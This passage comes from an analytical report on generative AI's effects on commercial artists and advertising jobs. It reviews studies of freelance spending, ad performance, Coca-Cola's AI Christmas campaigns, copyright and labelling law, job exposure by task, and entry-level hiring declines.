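| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

The AI share is now nine times what the freelance share was in 2021, so most AI spending must go to something other than replacing freelancers.

Stevens estimates that the companies that had relied most on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. The next group spent 30 cents more. Neither amount includes the wages of the employee who now writes the instructions and checks the results, so the true saving is smaller.

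The study probably overstates how many companies stopped because of AI. It includes only companies that bought freelance work in both the first and second quarters of 2022. Some of them would have finished their projects and stopped anyway, and Stevens doesn't show how many customers the platforms normally lose over several years. The companies most dependent on freelancers had also spent unusually large amounts in late 2021, so part of the later fall in their spending may be a return to normal.

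The study provides little evidence about artists in particular because its figures don't separate design from programming or writing, and don't count payments to Midjourney or Adobe as AI spending. They also leave out payroll, so a company that hired a designer to do its freelancers' work would look the same as one that replaced the freelancers with software.

### Whether employees will follow

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), economists at Ramp, later combined Ramp's payment records with staff numbers that the data company Revelio Labs draws from online career profiles. Their study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, covered 21,559 American firms and compared light and heavy users of AI with similar firms that adopted it later.

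Over the two years after adoption, the heaviest spenders employed about 10 percent more people than the comparison firms, and 12 percent more at entry level. Their marketing staff grew by around 6 percent, though this estimate is less certain. Light users, who were most of the adopters, showed no clear change in staff numbers.

The study shows no sign that companies that replace freelancers with AI go on to dismiss their employees, and some sign would be expected if they did. But the companies that spent the most on AI had only 27 employees on average and were mostly in technology, finance and professional services. A start-up that expects to grow may buy AI and hire people at the same time, without one causing the other. The study also has no separate figures for designers.

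Payroll records from the company ADP show worse results for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while it remained stable for experienced employees. The two findings can both be right, because one study follows firms that pay for AI and the other follows occupations across many employers. Like freelancers, beginners often do well-defined tasks and know little about the company, and an employer can stop hiring them without paying severance.

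An experienced designer is harder to replace. Suppose a company has one designer, who earns $62,960 a year, and AI takes over part of her work. If the company dismisses her, it has to buy the remaining work from freelancers, who charge twice her hourly pay and have to learn the brand's visual style. It also owes her three months' severance, or $15,740. The table leaves out benefits and the price of the software.

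| Share of her work that AI does | Yearly cost of buying the rest from freelancers | Yearly saving | Time to recover the severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $75,552 | none, as costs rise by $12,592 | never |
| 60% | $50,368 | $12,592 | 15 months |
| 80% | $25,184 | $37,776 | 5 months |

A company would stop ordering banners from a freelancer as soon as AI could make them, but it has no reason to dismiss a salaried designer until AI does more than half of her job. This protection is much weaker in a large team. If AI does 40 percent of the work of five similar designers, three can do the rest. The company saves two salaries without hiring any freelancers, and it can avoid severance by waiting for two people to leave. Content studios where many people do similar work are therefore more likely than companies with a single designer to lose jobs the way the freelance market did.

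Freelancers' losses can make a salaried job safer when the work moves in-house. The designer who no longer has to make banners could use the free time, and the same software, to produce illustrations that her company used to commission from freelancers. BlueFocus likewise wanted its own staff to do more of the work when it stopped hiring outside designers in 2023.

The timing is consistent with AI affecting freelancers first and employees later. Image jobs on freelance platforms began to fall in 2022, while the official count of American graphic designers on payrolls didn't drop until May 2025. But the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could have produced the same sequence.

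Ramp and Revelio Labs could test the link more directly, since they hold payment and staff records for the same companies. They could find companies that stopped buying freelance design and count their staff designers over the following three years. These companies should employ fewer designers than similar companies that kept using freelancers if AI was replacing artists in general, and as many or more if they had brought the work in-house.

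## Whether AI-made advertising is good enough for clients and audiences

Doing better work than the software protects a staff artist's job only if that work gets clients better results. Employers have little reason to pay for better pictures if generated advertisements sell as well as human ones, but if audiences respond badly to generated ones, some demand for human work will last, however cheap the software becomes.

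A difference in quality matters most to clients who spend a lot on showing their advertisements. In the earlier coffee example, AI cut the cost of 180 files by $1,070. Suppose the AI versions sell 5 percent less per view. A client that spends $5,000 on media loses about $250 worth of advertising and should still use AI, while one that spends $1 million loses about $50,000 and should pay the designer. The savings and the loss are equal at a media budget of $21,400.

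### People working with an AI partner

In October 2024, Ju and Aral gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make display advertisements for a think tank's annual report (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025). Some worked in pairs, and the others each worked with an AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could chat, write text, and choose or generate pictures.

| Measure | One person with AI, compared with two people |
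|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | +50% |
| Quality of the text, on a 7-point scale | +0.32 |
| Quality of the image, on a 7-point scale | −0.14 |
| Click rate on the social network X | no clear difference |
| Cost per click on X | no clear difference |

One person with AI made about three quarters as many advertisements as two people together. An employer that needed a fixed number of advertisements could manage with a third fewer people. But both members of a human pair had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it, and nobody in the experiment worked alone without AI, so some of the gain may come from not having to agree with a colleague.

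Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X in early 2025 and recorded 7,546 clicks from almost 5 million views. They estimated that the AI teams' advertisements had a click rate between 6 percent below and 4 percent above that of the human pairs' advertisements, which rules out a large difference. Better text brought slightly more clicks, but better images had no clear effect.

The lower image scores probably come from how the teams chose and revised pictures, since both kinds of team could use the same image generator, DALL-E 3. The scores don't show that people draw better than AI. The participants were members of the public rather than designers, so the experiment shows that AI can stand in for an untrained colleague, which is much easier than replacing an art director.

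### AI images against human images

For *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) used seven image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, to make 10,320 marketing images. According to TUM, the Munich university where two of them work, the study drew on more than 250,000 human ratings and 173,000 views of real advertisements. The AI images could beat human-made ones on quality, realism and click rates.

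Real advertisers got a more modest result with an older model. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. The study compared 4,633 advertisements, some with AI images and some without, by matching each with "siblings" that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign.

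Before any adjustment, 0.76 percent of views led to a click for the AI images and 0.65 percent for the human ones. Among siblings, the click rates didn't differ significantly. In campaigns aimed at sales, the share of clicks that led to a purchase didn't clearly differ either.

Exner and colleagues then asked people to rate how much each picture looked like AI. The next table converts their estimates into percentages.

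| How the picture looks | Clicks on an AI image, compared with a human-made image that looks the same |
|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | +33% |
| Hard to tell | +3% |
| Definitely AI-made | −21% |

People weren't good at telling AI images from human-made ones. They judged only 41 percent of the AI images, and 25 percent of the human-made ones, to be likely or definitely AI. Strong colours made them suspect AI, often correctly. Large faces and attractive compositions made them less suspicious, although the AI tool produced more of both.

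In a third study, Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose found that advertising images made entirely by AI got up to 19 percent more clicks than those made by human experts, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. Using AI to modify the experts' work brought no significant improvement. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, an article from the marketing software company Dataiads, reports that the field test covered 105,999 views on Google's display network.

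According to The Decoder, the researchers reasoned that an image generator has less freedom over composition and colour when it has to work around an existing picture, and people found the altered advertisements less realistic.

The newest field result also favours AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a study in which a carefully designed AI system got more clicks than human designers. The system also beat an AI model optimised only for attractive pictures. This suggests that much of the advantage came from how the researchers built the system, so a marketing assistant with an ordinary image generator may not get the same result.

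On clicks, AI-made ads did about as well as human-made ones when tested with a 2023 tool, and better in the latest tests. This trend is only suggestive, because each study used different products, audiences and human competitors. Exner and colleagues made a small direct comparison by regenerating 48 of their images with newer models. The images from Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, looked less artificial, but people were still unsure whether many of them were AI-made. No study that named its model tested the generators available in late 2026.

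### Which use of AI removes jobs

Claims that AI advertisements "work" often mix up three ways of using the software, which have different effects on employment.

| Use | Result | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the whole picture | As many clicks as human work, or more (Exner and colleagues, NYU Stern) | Removes the work of making the picture, though someone still orders and chooses it |
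| AI edits human work | No gain in clicks for pictures (NYU Stern) | Keeps the original artist but can remove retouching and adaptation |
| A person directs AI | 50 percent more advertisements per person, with similar click rates (Ju and Aral) | The same output needs a third fewer people |

AI that makes the whole picture is the most direct threat to illustrators and photographers. But retouchers' jobs may also be at risk, even though AI editing didn't improve advertisements' performance. A company that turns one advertisement into 180 files wants each version to work as well as the original at a lower cost, so AI editing could save a lot of labour without bringing more clicks.

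When a person directs AI, the team in Ju and Aral's experiment could keep everyone employed only if clients ordered 50 percent more advertisements.

Some AI advertising does not replace any workers. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes a test in which an Indian online shop sent each customer a video of an AI-generated presenter speaking a script tailored to them. No retailer would have paid an actor and a film crew to record a separate message for every customer. The personalised videos got 9.4 percent more clicks than personalised image advertisements and 6.5 percent more than a generic video.

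AI editing does better with words. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports three large field tests of promotional emails and phone notifications, in which the best version refined by AI beat the best human version by 36 to 47 percent. But AI had many more attempts. One email test compared 25 AI versions with seven human ones, so an AI version would have won 78 percent of the time even if both groups were equally good. The size of the lead and the number of AI versions near the top are therefore better evidence than the fact that an AI version won.

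### Clicks and sales

An advertisement can attract clicks without selling much. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports a study, conducted with the research firm Ipsos, that tested 20 advertisements for ten brands on 3,000 Americans. Viewers could hardly tell which ones AI had made, but the human-made advertisements scored higher on predicted short-term sales. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, concludes that AI lowers the cost of work that looks acceptable but may be less effective than marketers think.

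The Ipsos study is the best evidence that the quality of human work still matters to clients, because its result doesn't depend on viewers disliking AI. But Ipsos predicted sales from people's responses and didn't count purchases. It also tested only 20 advertisements, so even with 3,000 respondents, two or three unusually good human ads could account for the human lead.

Actual sales figures are rare. In one of the online retail experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a shopping platform used AI to write the titles of its Google advertisements. Sales fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Because the test changed only text, it can't show whether a generated picture sells products as well as a photographer's.

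For small display advertisements, which make up much of the routine work, the evidence is already bad for artists. Most clients will be satisfied with an AI-made picture that gets as many clicks as an artist's if it costs almost nothing. For a television advertisement with a large media budget, even the uncertain disadvantage Ipsos found could cost more than AI saves.

### When audiences know that AI made it

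Telling people that an advertisement was made with AI can reverse its advantage over human work. In the study by Lee and colleagues, disclosure cut click rates by 31.5 percent. If that drop is relative to the same AI advertisements without a label, an advertisement that gets 19 percent more clicks than human work when unlabelled would get 18 percent fewer when labelled (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.815).

Research on disclosure outside advertising has had similar but less consistent results. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. But it also cites studies in which labels on social media posts barely changed people's willingness to engage with the posts. Readers reacted better to generated news pictures when the publisher explained that they protected someone's privacy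 than when it said they saved money, which is usually the only one of these reasons that advertisers have.

Some people choose AI advertisements even when they know AI made them. In a test of persuasive techniques in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred the AI version 59.1 percent of the time. Recognising it as AI lowered that preference by 21 percentage points, but 29.4 percent of participants chose AI content despite knowing its source.

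Audiences may also say that a picture "looks like AI" partly because they dislike it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit the pictures they like to human artists, regardless of who or what made them. Some raters in the Taboola study may therefore have called a picture AI-made only because they found it unattractive. An unattractive picture would get fewer clicks anyway, so the 21 percent penalty in the table above can't be attributed entirely to prejudice against AI.

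### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

The best-known test of public opinion is Coca-Cola's 2024 remake, using generative AI, of "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 advertisement about a convoy of red lorries. Artists and people in the industry attacked the remake, and one popular comment called it "the most soulless commercial possible". Yet MediaPost reported that it scored 5.9 stars when System1, a company that predicts an advertisement's success from viewers' emotions, tested it on people who didn't know that AI had made it.

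Coca-Cola released new AI versions in 2025 and got the same criticism. TechRadar's *Coca-Cola faces backlash again for missing the spirit of the holidays* (2025) found the pictures better but still without warmth. The advertisement again scored 5.9, the highest possible, and System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports that only a few viewers complained about AI. The Grocer reported that this time the film carried an on-screen label, "Created with Real Magic AI". Either the label did little harm or most viewers didn't notice it.

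Online criticism was also a small share of the discussion. The monitoring company Truescope classed 93.8 percent of the reactions as neutral and 1.5 percent as negative, according to Marketing-Interactive. Islam ElDessouky, a Coca-Cola vice president, told Food Dive that the film was "one of our top-tested ads in history" and brought business results, but he gave no figures.

System1's score is good evidence that ordinary viewers enjoyed the film, but poor evidence that AI is as good as a human film crew, because the lorries, the music and the idea all came from the 1995 original. System1 credits much of the film's success to these familiar elements. System1 executive Vanessa Chin told MediaPost that Coca-Cola could have relied on the old film and avoided the backlash.

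In 2025 ElDessouky said Coca-Cola would "keep going at it", but a year later the company made its main American Christmas advertisement, "Enjoy Joy", without AI. Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) attributes the change to the public's lukewarm reception, and Kelly's *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (2026) also links it to the backlash. In its published explanation, the company talked about finding new ways to make Coca-Cola part of the season. If the press is right, public criticism can change a client's mind even when test scores are excellent.

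Coca-Cola has only partly retreated from AI-made advertising. In October 2026, its Fanta brand ran an AI-made Halloween advertisement. *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (Foley, 2026) compared it with the Christmas films.

Neither choice affects many salaried artists. The AI film still needed people to assemble it, reportedly from 70,000 generated clips. Watching five seconds of each clip would take about 97 hours. WPP's Coca-Cola team, WPP Open X, developed both the 2025 campaign and "Enjoy Joy", so the agency group kept the client either way. A brand makes only a few such films a year, but it makes thousands of smaller advertisements that the press doesn't review.

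### Brands that look alike

An advertisement can perform well on its own and still make a brand harder to recognise. Ju and Aral found that AI teams wrote advertisements with more similar wording than human pairs did. People who left more of the writing to the AI produced text that was better on average but also more alike. Teams that kept their messages to the task avoided this problem, so a skilled art director could presumably limit it. In their work on stock images, described earlier, Goldberg and Lam found that AI pictures also look much alike.

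Most experiments took place while AI advertising was still rare, so they can't measure how much it hurts a brand when its competitors all use the same software. Taboola's AI tool, for example, produced only about 3 percent of the images on the platform after its launch. A bright, polished picture stands out when most competitors use ordinary photographs, but that advantage may disappear once they use AI too.

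Some companies now advertise the absence of AI. Levi's made its 2026 Christmas campaign with clay animation, and *Levi's claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat* (Karlovitch, 2026) presents the handmade look as a contrast to AI content. Such campaigns create work for animators, but they are a niche because handmade advertising attracts attention only while most advertising looks different.

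### Copyright, likeness and labels

Clients also have a legal reason to keep people involved. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make someone the author of a generated picture, so the picture gets no copyright. A rival could copy a coffee brand's purely generated picture of a kitchen, although trademark law would still protect the brand's name and logo. Copyright can still cover what a person adds, such as a drawing, substantial edits or an original arrangement.

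That hardly matters for a banner that runs for three weeks, but it matters a lot for a character like Opella's owl Nigel, which a company may want to own for decades. The safest course is to have an artist design the character, keep the sketches as proof, and use AI only to animate it.

A generated picture can also infringe someone else's copyright. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters. An advertiser that publishes a close copy of a protected work risks a claim even if its designer didn't mean to copy anything.

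AI-generated faces and voices also carry legal risk, because many American states give people control over the commercial use of their likeness. A hired model signs a release, but a generated model who happens to resemble a real one could lead to a dispute. Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose realistic AI-generated performers, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. In a national campaign, an advertiser could easily lose more money from the clicks the label deters than from the fine.

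The European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the start of its labelling duties. Companies must disclose "deep fakes", meaning generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and could pass as genuine. A convincing picture of a real hotel with a swimming pool it doesn't have would probably need a label, but a cartoon owl probably wouldn't.

These rules give photographers, models and character designers some protection. They protect production artists much less, because resizing an approved photograph creates no new face and puts no valuable copyright at risk.

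## Which jobs are most exposed, by task and by seniority

A production artist who fits one advertisement into 20 formats shares almost no tasks with a creative director who decides what the advertisement should be about. An average for all commercial artists therefore hides most of the difference in their exposure to AI. Four tests help rank the jobs.

1. The output is standard. The more closely a picture or text has to follow a pattern, the less the software has to decide. In its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that translating a document left the AI few decisions, while building a website left it many.
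2. People can judge the quality at a glance. One person can approve hundreds of generated pictures in an hour if the bad ones are obvious. A film takes as long to check as it takes to watch, and a client who can't read Polish can't check a Polish slogan at all.
3. Errors are cheap. A studio can replace an ugly banner the same day, but wrong betting odds can bring in a regulator. O*NET OnLine scores the consequences of a graphic designer's mistakes at only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Agencies are more cautious about the software's mistakes. According to Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026), 63 percent name accuracy and bias as a barrier to using AI more widely, and 62 percent name legal concerns.
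4. The job depends little on clients, physical presence or final responsibility. Someone has to win the client's trust, stand behind the camera and answer for the campaign if it goes wrong.

The table shows how many of these tests each job meets. Four means very high exposure, three high, two medium, and one or none low. For several jobs, the best evidence is Bloomberry's count of job postings, which compared January to October 2025 with 2024. "Judgement" marks ratings that rest mainly on the tests because there is little direct evidence about the job.

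| Job | Exposure (tests met) | Reason | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and adaptation artist | Very high (4), judgement | Formats are fixed and most faults are easy to see | Opella's team makes over 20,000 pieces, mostly adaptations, with AI |
| Stock photographer | Very high (4) | Customers choose finished pictures and never meet the photographer | Goldberg and Lam: sales of human-made images 28% lower where AI images were allowed |
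| Retoucher | High (3), judgement | Cleaning up pictures is repetitive, but a wrong product colour is costly | Adobe: 58% of US photo professionals make substantial use of AI to remove distracting backgrounds |
| Product photographer and crew | High (3) | Scans can replace many catalogue shoots, but the product must be right | Bloomberry: postings for all photographers −28% |
| Spot illustrator (small pictures beside articles) | High (3) | Errors are cheap, though each picture is different | Chin and colleagues: illustration's share of Upwork posts −11% in a year |
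| Storyboard artist | High (3), judgement | Rough frames stay inside the production team, though each film needs its own | CVL Economics: about 15% of film, television and animation leaders named illustrators, storyboard artists or animators as vulnerable |
| Junior copywriter | High (3) | Headlines and product texts are short, but false claims are costly | Bloomberry: postings for all writers −28% |
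| Translator of advertisements | High (2, raised one level), judgement | The original fixes most of the answer, but clients often can't judge the result | Klarna cut spending on outside suppliers, including translators |
| Concept artist (designs characters and settings) | Medium (2), judgement | Early sketches are cheap to redo, but the design must be original and work in the finished game or film | Only artists' own reports, such as those to Jiang and colleagues |
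| Motion designer (animates text and graphics) | Medium (2), judgement | Corrections are cheap, but someone has to watch the timing | Chin and colleagues: video and animation's share of Upwork posts +16% |
| Video editor | Medium (2), judgement | Corrections are cheap, but the editor has to find a story in the footage | US payroll jobs −11.3% in the year to May 2025, cause unknown |
| 3D artist | Medium (2) | Product models copy a real object, but errors spread to every picture made from them | Bloomberry: postings for computer graphic artists −33% |
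| Art director | Low (0) | Chooses the idea, directs others and deals with the client | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 4.2% more jobs projected by 2035 |
| Creative director | Low (0) | Answers for the whole campaign | Bloomberry: postings held up better than those for jobs that carry out the work |

Translators are rated one level above their score because clients buy machine translation even when they can't judge its quality. Meta, for example, already translates video voiceovers automatically. Product photographers would not have met the fourth test a few years ago, when every picture needed someone in a studio. They now meet it for products that a company can scan once and show in any setting.

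Exposure can also vary widely within a job title, because the work differs. An editor who cuts a 30-second film into ten shorter versions does adaptation and is about as exposed as a layout artist, while an editor who shapes a story from 20 hours of interviews is much less exposed.

### The ILO's scores and Anthropic's usage data

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, scores how much of each occupation's work generative AI could attempt. Its latest scores are in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). According to *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), the study used Polish labour data, surveys of workers and expert reviews, and sorted occupations into four levels of exposure. About a quarter of the world's workers have some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest level.

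Graphic and multimedia designers score 49 percent for exposure to generative AI, up 7 points since 2023, according to Singulariki, a website that compiles data on occupations. They rank in the 88th percentile of 427 occupations but fall in the second-lowest of four exposure levels. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* calls transformation, not replacement, the most likely outcome for exposed jobs.

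The 49 percent score fits the middle of the job table, but it can't confirm the ranking because it is the same for someone who resizes banners all day and someone who designs a new brand. It also describes only what AI could do, and it relies on Polish job descriptions, which may not match how an American or Indian studio divides the work.

Anthropic calculates a job's observed exposure from the time its tasks take. Time spent on tasks that people hand over to Claude counts in full, and time spent on tasks they do together with Claude counts half. If a designer spent 20 percent of her week on the first kind of task and 30 percent on the second, her exposure would be 20 plus 15, or 35 percent. Anthropic reports that computer programmers are the most exposed, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives and data entry staff.

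In Anthropic's January 2026 data, as reproduced by Singulariki, people worked with Claude in 48.5 percent of conversations about graphic designers' tasks and handed the task over in 46.5 percent. An AI model judged that a person was still needed in 97 percent of conversations about arranging pictures and type. This is compatible with the very high exposure rating for layout and adaptation artists, because those conversations were about choosing an arrangement, whereas an adaptation artist mostly applies one that an art director has already approved.

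These data are seriously limited as evidence about artists because they leave out people who make pictures with Midjourney or Adobe Firefly, and they classify the task rather than the person. If a shop owner asks Claude for a logo, the conversation counts towards designers' exposure even though no designer is using the tool. Only 41 percent of the conversations about designers' tasks were for work.

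Measures of theoretical exposure depend even more on which software they include. In a study from OpenAI, graphic designers score 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only a language model is counted, 0.5 when tasks that need additional software get partial credit, and 1 when those tasks get full credit.

Even an accurate exposure score may not predict job losses well. Anthropic points to an earlier study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth.

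### Forrester's forecast for agencies

Forrester's *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030* forecasts that American advertising agencies and related companies will lose 32,000 jobs, or 7.5 percent of their workforce, to automation by 2030. Generative AI will account for nearly a third of the losses.

| Group | Share of losses | Jobs, if the shares refer to generative AI's third |
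|---|---|---|
| Clerical staff | 28% | about 3,000 |
| Sales and related staff | 22% | about 2,300 |
| Market research and related staff | 18% | about 1,900 |
| Everyone else, including artists | 32% | about 3,400 |

The last column is calculated from Forrester's percentages. On this reading, even if everyone in the last row were an artist, generative AI would remove fewer than 3,500 artists' jobs at these companies by 2030. Forrester expects creative jobs to make up a larger share of agency employment. It found that originality lowers a job's risk of automation more than any other factor, which agrees with the low ratings for art and creative directors. It also expects agencies to replace their mix of low-paid juniors and senior managers with highly paid creators who use AI.

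In *Power, Precision, And Production Create A New Media Agency Landscape*, Forrester later rounded the total up to 33,000 but applied it to advertising, customer experience and marketing jobs. In October 2025, it estimated that agencies had cut an average of 8 percent of staff that year and forecast a 15 percent reduction in 2026. Together, the two cuts would remove 22 percent of jobs, almost three times the share Forrester had expected automation to remove by 2030. It quoted the head of one holding company as saying, "By 2028, we'll double profits and halve the people."

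Forrester's forecast for 2027 covers more causes than its forecast for 2026, so it doesn't strictly replace the earlier one. For 2026, AdNews' *Forrester has some dark predictions for agencies in 2026* lists automation, redundancies and efficiency. A year later, Forrester predicted that the independent agency sector would shrink by 20 percent in 2027, according to MediaPost. Forrester also expects large companies to bring up to 60 percent of their templated content production in-house, according to KampaignLab's *The Future of Agencies in 2027* (2026). That would hurt agencies' adaptation artists first, though advertisers could hire some of them.

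Total employment is a poor check on these forecasts because it reflects job losses from every cause, not just automation. American advertising, public relations and related services lost 54,000 jobs in the year to May 2025, a fall of 9.9 percent, according to Digiday's *How employment is projected to transform in media during the AI era*. That is more than Forrester had expected automation to remove by 2030. Forrester warns in *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* that many companies blame AI for cuts they made for financial reasons. It expects companies to quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI.

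### Job postings by title

Bloomberry's count is the most useful of the four measures for ranking jobs, because it separates occupations that the others combine. The study used software to sort nearly 180 million job postings from around the world into 650 job titles.

Postings for computer graphic artists fell by 33 percent in 2025, while postings for all jobs fell by 8 percent, so the artists' drop relative to the market was about 27 percent. Their postings had already fallen by 12 percent in 2024, making the two-year drop 41 percent. Postings for photographers and writers also fell in both years. Bloomberry found that graphic designers did better than those groups, which it attributes to the time designers spend interpreting clients' comments.

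The drop for computer graphic artists is larger than a medium exposure rating for 3D artists would suggest. But the category also includes technical artists and visual effects artists, whose hiring depends on how many games and films are in production. AI can also create work for 3D artists, because a company that makes digital twins of its products needs someone to build and check the models. Counting product modelling jobs separately from game and film jobs would show whether the medium rating is too low.

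The study's main weakness is that Bloomberry looked for the biggest declines first and then for explanations. Postings fell by 29 percent for compliance specialists and 28 percent for sustainability specialists, and Bloomberry attributes both declines to politics rather than AI. The postings data alone can't show that the decline for photographers has a different cause. The article elsewhere gives 25 percent for sustainability specialists, so differences of a few points between jobs mean little.

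The study measured job postings rather than hires. It took the postings from company websites, so it misses studios that recruit by word of mouth and most freelance commissions.

### A designer's week

High exposure doesn't always put a job at risk. Suppose an in-house designer works 40 hours a week, and her employer gives her software that makes images and adapts finished layouts. The hours below are assumptions.

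| Task | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and calls | 8 | 8 |
| Research and ideas | 4 | 3 |
| Finding and making images | 7 | 2 |
| Designing layouts | 8 | 6 |
| Adapting layouts to other formats | 7 | 1 |
| Corrections after feedback | 4 | 3 |
| Preparing final files | 2 | 1 |
| Checking the software's work | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 28 |

AI speeds up tasks that used to take 32 of the designer's 40 weekly hours, so her exposure is 80 percent. But it saves her only 12 hours, or 30 percent, and the remaining 28 hours of work still need a designer. Three designers like her would have 84 hours of work left, slightly more than two could do in a normal week. The company could manage with one fewer only if it had at least four.

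Now suppose a production artist spends 35 hours a week adapting layouts and five in meetings. At the same speed, AI cuts the adaptation to five hours. With five hours of meetings and five of checking, the week's work takes 15 hours, so one person could do the work of two. The production artist's exposure is 88 percent, hardly more than the designer's, but the job is at far greater risk.

Economists have proposed several reasons for this difference. Anthropic cites a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which a job may not shrink until AI has reached every part of it. For example, a designer who generates images with AI can spend the hours she saves on better layouts, which can make the images more useful. Hampole and colleagues argue that high average exposure lowers demand for workers, but that this effect is weaker when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Autor and Thompson stress how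 much expertise the remaining tasks require.

All three arguments depend on the worker having other useful work to do. The designer has such work as long as her employer wants better layouts or more of them. The production artist would first have to learn to design, and production jobs often go to people early in their careers.

### How routine work trained beginners

Resizing an advertisement into 20 formats is dull, but it teaches a beginner which headlines still work in a narrow banner and how much of a picture can be cut before it stops making sense. Junior retouchers learn how light falls on glass and skin. Assistant editors who log footage see every take the editor rejects. In each case, a more experienced colleague corrects the work and often explains why.

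Agencies could train beginners cheaply because they needed the beginners' work anyway. Suppose a beginner earns $40,000 a year and does resizing and retouching that would otherwise cost the agency $35,000. Training the beginner then costs a net $5,000 a year. If software lowers the value of that work to $10,000, the net cost rises to $30,000. The agency may never get this money back, since more than a quarter of staff at British creative agencies left in a single year. Each agency would do better to hire designers trained elsewhere, but if they all do so, there will soon be too few trained designers to hire.

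In a June 2026 white paper, the 4As, the trade body for American agencies, and the consultancy DBC warned of a "hollowed-out" middle management over the next decade, according to MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry*. SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI* reports that the share of American agency staff aged 20 to 24 has dropped from just over 10 percent a few years ago to slightly more than 6 percent. It also reports a 10 percent decline in "staff level" jobs since 2022, without defining the term.

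If total employment stayed about the same, as SmartBrief reports, agencies now have roughly 40 percent fewer people in this age group. But Digiday reports a 9.9 percent loss across advertising and public relations, so the total may have fallen, which would make the drop among young people even larger. In Britain, the number of agency staff aged 25 and under fell by 19 percent in one year.

The white paper's evidence on causes is weaker. According to the 4As, it draws on the views of agency heads and personnel managers. The 4As acknowledges in its summary that AI "may not be eliminating agency jobs yet". Banderas Coffinet, the trade body's head of talent, also names hybrid work, mergers and economic pressure as causes. One former agency head quoted by MediaPost says the industry "quietly killed" an apprenticeship in which beginners learned by being around experienced colleagues. Working from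 home can end that kind of learning even at an agency that doesn't use AI.

In another survey, the company Sunup found that 57 percent of senior American agency leaders had slowed or paused entry-level hiring, according to EMARKETER's *AI is taking entry level ad jobs*. Beginners aren't simply moving to advertisers' in-house marketing departments, which had 8.6 percent fewer entry-level and associate jobs in 2025 than in 2024, according to another article from the 4As.

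In Australia, 1 percent of digital advertising vacancies are for beginners, while half require at least six years of experience (McCleery (2026), in *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*). Vacancies equal 2.4 percent of jobs there, so there is about one beginner opening per 4,000 jobs. The survey covered only 54 organisations, and a Publicis executive disputed the finding, citing her group's junior hiring.

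### Young workers in American payroll data

The best evidence on young workers across the economy is still the ADP payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Its August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment for this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others.

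The gap among young workers has grown from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. The 16 percent in an earlier version of the study was calculated differently, so it isn't comparable with the 19 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than before, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

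The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly work with it. Designers' tasks split almost evenly between the two kinds of use, so this finding doesn't clearly predict what will happen to young designers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that AI is better with knowledge people can write down than with knowledge they gain through practice. A brand's rules on colours and margins can be written down, but designers learn through practice when to break them. Beginners know mostly what can be written down and need a job to learn the rest.

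The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap. The most and least exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and other possible causes explain part of the difference. The next table compares how young workers' employment changed in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms in the data since 2018.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
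|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Ability to work from home | −15.2 points |
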